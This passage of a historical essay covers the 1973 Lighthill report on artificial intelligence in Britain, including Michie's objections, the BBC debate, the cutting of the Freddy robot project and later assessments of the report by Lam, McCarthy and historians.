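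Michie first questioned Lighthill's method, asking whether he had overcome his inexperience and why he gave so few references that others could check. He also repeated that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans. Lighthill had an opportunity to do so before his July revision, because a meeting on Loch Tay in about June 1972 involved four American bodies, including the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Stanford Research Institute. The meeting's newsletter even printed a letter from him. Michie also asked whether the criticism of robots applied to British work and, if it did, why Lighthill had not asked to see the robot research when he visited Edinburgh. The published survey contains no answer because the passages on British work had been removed.

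Michie proposed "intelligence theory", rather than robots, as the link between automation and the study of the brain. He drew an analogy from Lighthill's own subject. Aerodynamics links the study of aircraft and birds, and wind tunnels are equipment for testing ideabout flight. Robots, he argued, are likewise only equipment for testing a theory. The analogy exposes a weakness in Lighthill's definition of category B. But aerodynamics already existed, and Michie conceded that the corresponding theory of intelligence was at "a primitive stage". He could list theorems about search and methods for learning and recognition, which was more than Lighthill had allowed for but well short of a science common to both fields.

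Michie also objected that Lighthill's three categories were remote from those used in the field, although he had drawn very similar ones in 1964. In a footnote, he proposed that the Engineering Board fund automation-oriented AI and the Science Board fund brain-oriented AI. He was resisting Sutherland's plan to take AI away from the Engineering Board, which funded him, but his proposed split was close to the one that followed from Lighthill's argument.

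### Who gained from the format

The format let Lighthill's critics respond at length. His survey filled 21 pages and the commentaries 24, with ten by Sutherland, eight by Michie, and three each by Needham and Longuet-Higgins. But the commentators had to argue using Lighthill's categories. All four worked in Britain, none was an industrial engineer who might have used the results, and the volume contains no reply from Lighthill.

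The Council had also asked people who depended on public grants to comment on one another's fields just before it divided the money. The disagreement at Edinburgh was old, but Longuet-Higgins now made his case against Michie's approach in a volume published by their funder. Needham and Sutherland had a different standing from the two Edinburgh men because Flowers's plan had included them in the group that would write the office view. This did not mean they agreed with Lighthill or with each other, but readers of the volume would have taken all four for outside commentators with equal standing.

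Sutherland's contribution was awkward for Michie even though they were on the same side. The Council could accept everything Sutherland wrote about the importance of basic AI and still decide to give the existing British groups little money for it. Michie contested this in his footnote and, rather than vouch for his own group, referred readers to a favourable outside assessment by Nils Nilsson of the Stanford Research Institute.

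Sutherland and Michie both asked for a PDP-10, which Lighthill's published survey does not mention. Sutherland wanted the machine so that visiting Americans and returning students could run the programs they already used. Michie wanted one installed early in "an active centre of British AI research", presumably his own, as the first step in a project to equip British computers with comparable software. He hoped the project would be at full speed by about 1977.

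## What the Council did next, and how the commission has been judged

*New Scientist* published Michie's article "Machine intelligence in the bicycle shed" on 22 February 1973, two months before the Paper symposium appeared. Michie wrote in his 1990 reply to Lam that the Council ended the Freddy robot project that February. The survey was soon circulating at Edinburgh. SIGART (1973), the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, told its members that *Firbush News*, the newsletter of the Loch Tay meetings, had reprinted it with comments by Meltzer in an issue dated March 1973.

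### The protests

In his preface to the symposium, Flowers invited readers to write to the Council about the importance of AI and how much support it should have. Nils Nilsson and ten other American researchers had written to him by 16 May. They called Edinburgh's work "well up in the main wave of progress" and technically comparable with the leading American projects. According to Alan Cane's report in *The Times*, which SIGART reprinted, they also believed that Lighthill's advice had lost Britain its early lead in fusion research. They presumably had his 1966 minority report in mind. Charles Rosen, a colleague of Nilsson's at the Stanford Research Institute, wrote to Flowers on 1 June.

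These were the specialists Michie had wanted Lighthill to consult, and they could judge a robot program far better than he could. They were also defending research much like their own. ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, provided about $4.5 million a year for American AI. Allen Hammond reported in *Science* that the agency was getting nervous about basic research, and many researchers told Hammond they feared that officials looking for savings would use Lighthill's report against them.

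McCarthy reviewed the report for the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974. He thought Lighthill's categories had no place for the field's main scientific work, the study of how information and problem solving are structured, regardless of the application or whether the solver is an animal or a machine. Sutherland had already defended basic research of this kind. McCarthy added an example of what researchers had learned by experiment. Lighthill wrote that a chess program's rules of thumb lay in the formula it uses to score positions. The first chess programmers had assumed the same, until they found that their programs usually failed because they never examined the right line of play.

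McCarthy also objected to Lighthill's comparison with automatic landing. He argued that conventional engineering worked there because radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position over a straight, clear runway. An aircraft that had to find a dirt strip by itself and avoid the cows and potholes on it would need AI.

But under the heading "Did We Deserve It?", McCarthy accepted part of the complaint. Too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program worked, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Some inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions that failed. He thought the field had been only moderately successful, and that nobody had written a comprehensive review because researchers were confused about what they had achieved. Flowers would have faced the same difficulty if he had asked a specialist for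 a survey in 1971.

In the summer of 1973 the BBC filmed Lighthill and three of his critics at the Royal Institution in London. The programme was part of *Controversy*, a series in which a speaker defended a contentious thesis before opponents and an audience (Cole, 2017). According to the listing for *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, the other speakers were Michie, Gregory and McCarthy.

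Sources disagree about the date of the BBC debate. *BBC TV* (2017), the web page for the recording from AIAI, University of Edinburgh, gives June 1973, and McCarthy's *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (1990) gives 1974. SIGART's date of 4 July 1973 is the safest, because the editor wrote it down three weeks later, before the broadcast. McCarthy recalled pointing out that scientists had studied turbulence for a century without fully understanding it. Lighthill, an authority on fluids, replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. The BBC cut this exchange, so McCarthy's memory is the only source for it.

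### What the Council refused and what it went on funding

The Council rejected Edinburgh's robotics proposals. Cane reported on 1 June that money from continental Europe was keeping Michie's team together, and that Michie expected the team to break up if no more support came by the end of the year. Michie was considering an industrial use for the robot and had begun talks with production engineers at Nottingham.

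The refusal came just as the robot was doing its best work. That summer Patricia Ambler, a member of the team, reported in SIGART's newsletter that Freddy II needed about an hour and a half to assemble a toy unattended. Lighthill might well have answered that this was too slow for a factory. The robot's builders valued its ability to identify parts in a jumble and plan what to do with them.

Other kinds of AI fared better. The Council kept separate funding routes for work on computing and automation and for work on the mind, and it created a panel for cognitive science. Longuet-Higgins had proposed the name "cognitive science" in his commentary, and Sutherland had asked for roughly this kind of panel. The arrangement suited psychologists and linguists who used computers, but work on the robot still didn't fit entirely within either route.

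Michie had hoped for the plan set out in the Computing Science Review, whose panel on long-range research had recommended about £500,000 for machine intelligence and at least one new major centre. In his reply to Lam, he complained that Lighthill's report had displaced this plan without proper authority. He wrote that the Council had endorsed the Review, whereas Flowers had commissioned Lighthill personally and had never referred the report to the Council.

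Michie was right that Flowers had departed from normal procedure. Flowers admitted this in his preface, explaining that he had not thought it possible to assemble "a dispassionate body of experts". But the document leaked to Michie was Flowers's own submission of the report to the Council. Michie also named a Council member who disagreed with Lighthill, Eric Eastwood, the chief scientist of the General Electric Company, which suggests that the Council had considered the matter.

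The argument continued after Sam Edwards succeeded Flowers as chairman in 1973. Agar cites a letter to Edwards from that December in which Rutovitz argued for category B with a practical example, a "crawler" that American engineers were planning to send to Mars. Radio signals take several minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could steer the crawler from moment to moment.

### Edinburgh in 1974

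The University of Edinburgh had its own reasons for acting, since its federation of departments had not stopped the quarrels. By Howe's account, the University Court appointed a committee under the physicist Norman Feather to review AI. The committee reported in 1974 and recommended keeping the research but reorganising it. The University replaced the School with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence under Meltzer and gave Michie a small separate group, the Machine Intelligence Research Unit. Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex.

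Lighthill's report probably made it easier to move Michie aside, since he no longer had the large grant that had made him powerful. But the quarrels predated the report, and the committee could have reached the same conclusion without it. The University kept supporting AI. Howe took over the new department in 1977, and its members worked on automated reasoning, models of thought and children's learning. David Warren wrote an efficient Prolog system there for the DECsystem-10, the American computer that Edinburgh had wanted.

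### How much the report caused

The usual account is that the report brought British AI to a halt. The introduction to the online *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and their funders that lasted almost ten years. Bushell calls the impact "seismic" and says money for basic AI research quickly dried up. The University of Edinburgh's *History of AI at Edinburgh* dates the end of the subject's first period to the report's publication. Michie called what followed an "AI winter", a phrase also used for later slumps in the American AI business.

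Fleck's history describes a more mixed outcome. Public spending on science was under pressure in many fields besides AI, several AI groups kept receiving grants, and some of the money moved between parts of the field. Work on language or memory could continue under the name of cognitive science while robotics lost its support. Someone who equated AI with Freddy would have seen a collapse, as Michie had good reason to.

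In 1972, a year before the symposium came out, the SRC did not renew the grant for Elcock's group at Aberdeen. The group had no famous robot and took no part in the Edinburgh quarrel. A British AI group could therefore lose its funding without any public attack by Lighthill. His private report could still have affected the decision if the SRC made it after March 1972, when the report reached Flowers.

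Likewise, if the Council ended the Freddy project in February 1973, the published volume cannot have been the cause, but the confidential version could have been. Hammond placed the Edinburgh cut in May and attributed it partly to Lighthill's criticisms. Michie's February date may refer to the decision, and Hammond's to when it took effect or became known. Hammond was reporting at the time, so Michie did not invent the link between the report and the cut afterwards.

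Michie's later recollections need some care because they conflict over what Lighthill asked to see. In his 1973 commentary, Michie questioned why Lighthill had not asked to see the robot research during his visit. In his reply to Lam, he wrote that Lighthill did ask to see the robot, but did not want anyone to run it or the project's leaders to explain it. In both versions, Lighthill showed little curiosity about the machine.

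Michie also wrote that most of the researchers who lost their jobs moved overseas, and that the most gifted were the most likely to go. He listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses from his own department between 1968 and 1973 to show what Britain had put at risk, but he gave no figures for the emigration. Some people moved within Britain, including Patrick Hayes, who was at Essex by July 1973.

There is little evidence that the report did comparable damage abroad. McCarthy thought it had probably harmed only Britain's competitive position. He blamed the field's troubles in the United States on the Mansfield Amendment, a law of the early 1970s that required the Defense Department to support only research with direct military relevance. He believed the law had pushed laboratories into short projects with no lasting results.

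### The verdicts of 1982 and 1990

In October 1982 Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer wrote a report on British AI research. They judged Lighthill's survey "right for its day" but, as Agar notes, they also wanted a "significant upgrading" of staff and facilities at Edinburgh, the place the survey had hurt most. Neither man came to the question fresh, since Lighthill had named both among the people who helped him, and Needham had supported him in the symposium.

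John Kingman, who chaired the Council's successor, wrote to Lighthill that month. Lighthill's confidential reply, dated 17 November 1982, dealt with Michie and the troubles at Edinburgh. He blamed those troubles for the departures of both Longuet-Higgins and Gregory, and maintained that the changes of direction and organisation after his report had been a great help. He was at best half right about Longuet-Higgins, who had been unhappy at Edinburgh for years but resigned only after siding with Lighthill in print. Bushell thinks that taking Lighthill's side probably hastened his move.

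In a 1986 interview, which Michie quoted in his reply to Lam, Lighthill gave a more scientific account of his purpose. He said he had wanted to dampen enthusiasm for progress through cooperation between biologists and computer scientists, so that each side could develop as it needed. Michie replied that British AI had employed no neurobiologists at the time, but many people who studied perception and thought. He considered their cooperation with programmers central to the subject, and pointed out that trained psychologists had been essential to Freddy.

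The fullest attempt to check Lighthill's judgments came in December 1990, when *Lighthill and Alvey* (1990) examined the British experience in a special issue of The Knowledge Engineering Review. Martin Lam, the former civil servant, went through the survey topic by topic and concluded that Lighthill got "probably more things right than wrong".

Lam found that Lighthill had been right about machines that read print, which were on sale by 1990, and about the difficulty of recognising ordinary speech, but too pessimistic about machine translation. The European Commission was using a program called Systran to produce rough but usable translations of official documents, although Lam credited this mostly to conventional computing. Lighthill had also underestimated how far human knowledge could limit the combinatorial explosion. XCON, a program for configuring computer orders, used thousands of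 specialists' rules to do a job that blind search could not have done. Lam counted XCON partly in Lighthill's favour because it succeeded by staying within a narrow subject.

Lam judged techniques mostly by whether they had found a use, and McCarthy complained that Lam had ignored the science. McCarthy's example was a formal logic, developed since the late 1970s, for conclusions that people withdraw when they learn more. A person who is told that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety can fly, then drops that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Ordinary logic cannot do this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Lam answered that few working programs used the new logic.

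Karen Sparck Jones, of Cambridge's Computer Laboratory, and Martin Lam also disagreed in *Comments on Martin Lam's article* about how much anyone should have expected of AI. Sparck Jones pointed out that Cambridge had about twenty-five graduate students in biology for every one in AI, and she found it surprising that such a small, young field had achieved as much as it had. Lam replied that biology attracted students because it had produced results.

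Lam was less consistent about the report's influence. He thought it had damaged AI's reputation during the 1970s, mainly among people who had never read it and knew only that it was unfavourable. Yet he denied that Lighthill's forecasts had been self-fulfilling, since AI was a worldwide field. Michie answered that this was no comfort to British researchers. In his rejoinder, Lam retreated to saying that nobody could test whether AI would have thrived without Lighthill. That is true of the field as a whole, but the loss of Freddy is much easier to trace to the report.

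### The historians' explanations

Fleck saw the affair as established disciplines defending their rank against a newcomer. His account helps explain the resentment at Edinburgh, where AI researchers had large grants and few students, and the weight people gave to a Lucasian professor's opinion of a subject that was new to him. It is less convincing about the commentators. Longuet-Higgins worked in AI but wanted it to serve the sciences of the mind, and Needham spoke for computing, itself a young discipline. Their views make more sense as a dispute over where AI belonged and who should pay for it.

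Agar explained the report by Lighthill's own beliefs about useful research and the guidance he received from the Council. This accounts for the report's content better than Fleck's explanation does, since Lighthill was quite willing to support new work that crossed disciplines. But Fleck's point about rank and Lam's picture of committees grateful for a confident opinion better explain why the report was so influential once Lighthill had submitted it.

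In December 2025 Bushell told the story through Longuet-Higgins's papers and put more weight on the Council's worries about results and costs. His contribution is to show how the affair ended a working relationship that was already failing. His description of funding drying up fits Michie's robot group, but it is too strong for British AI as a whole if Fleck is right about the grants that continued.
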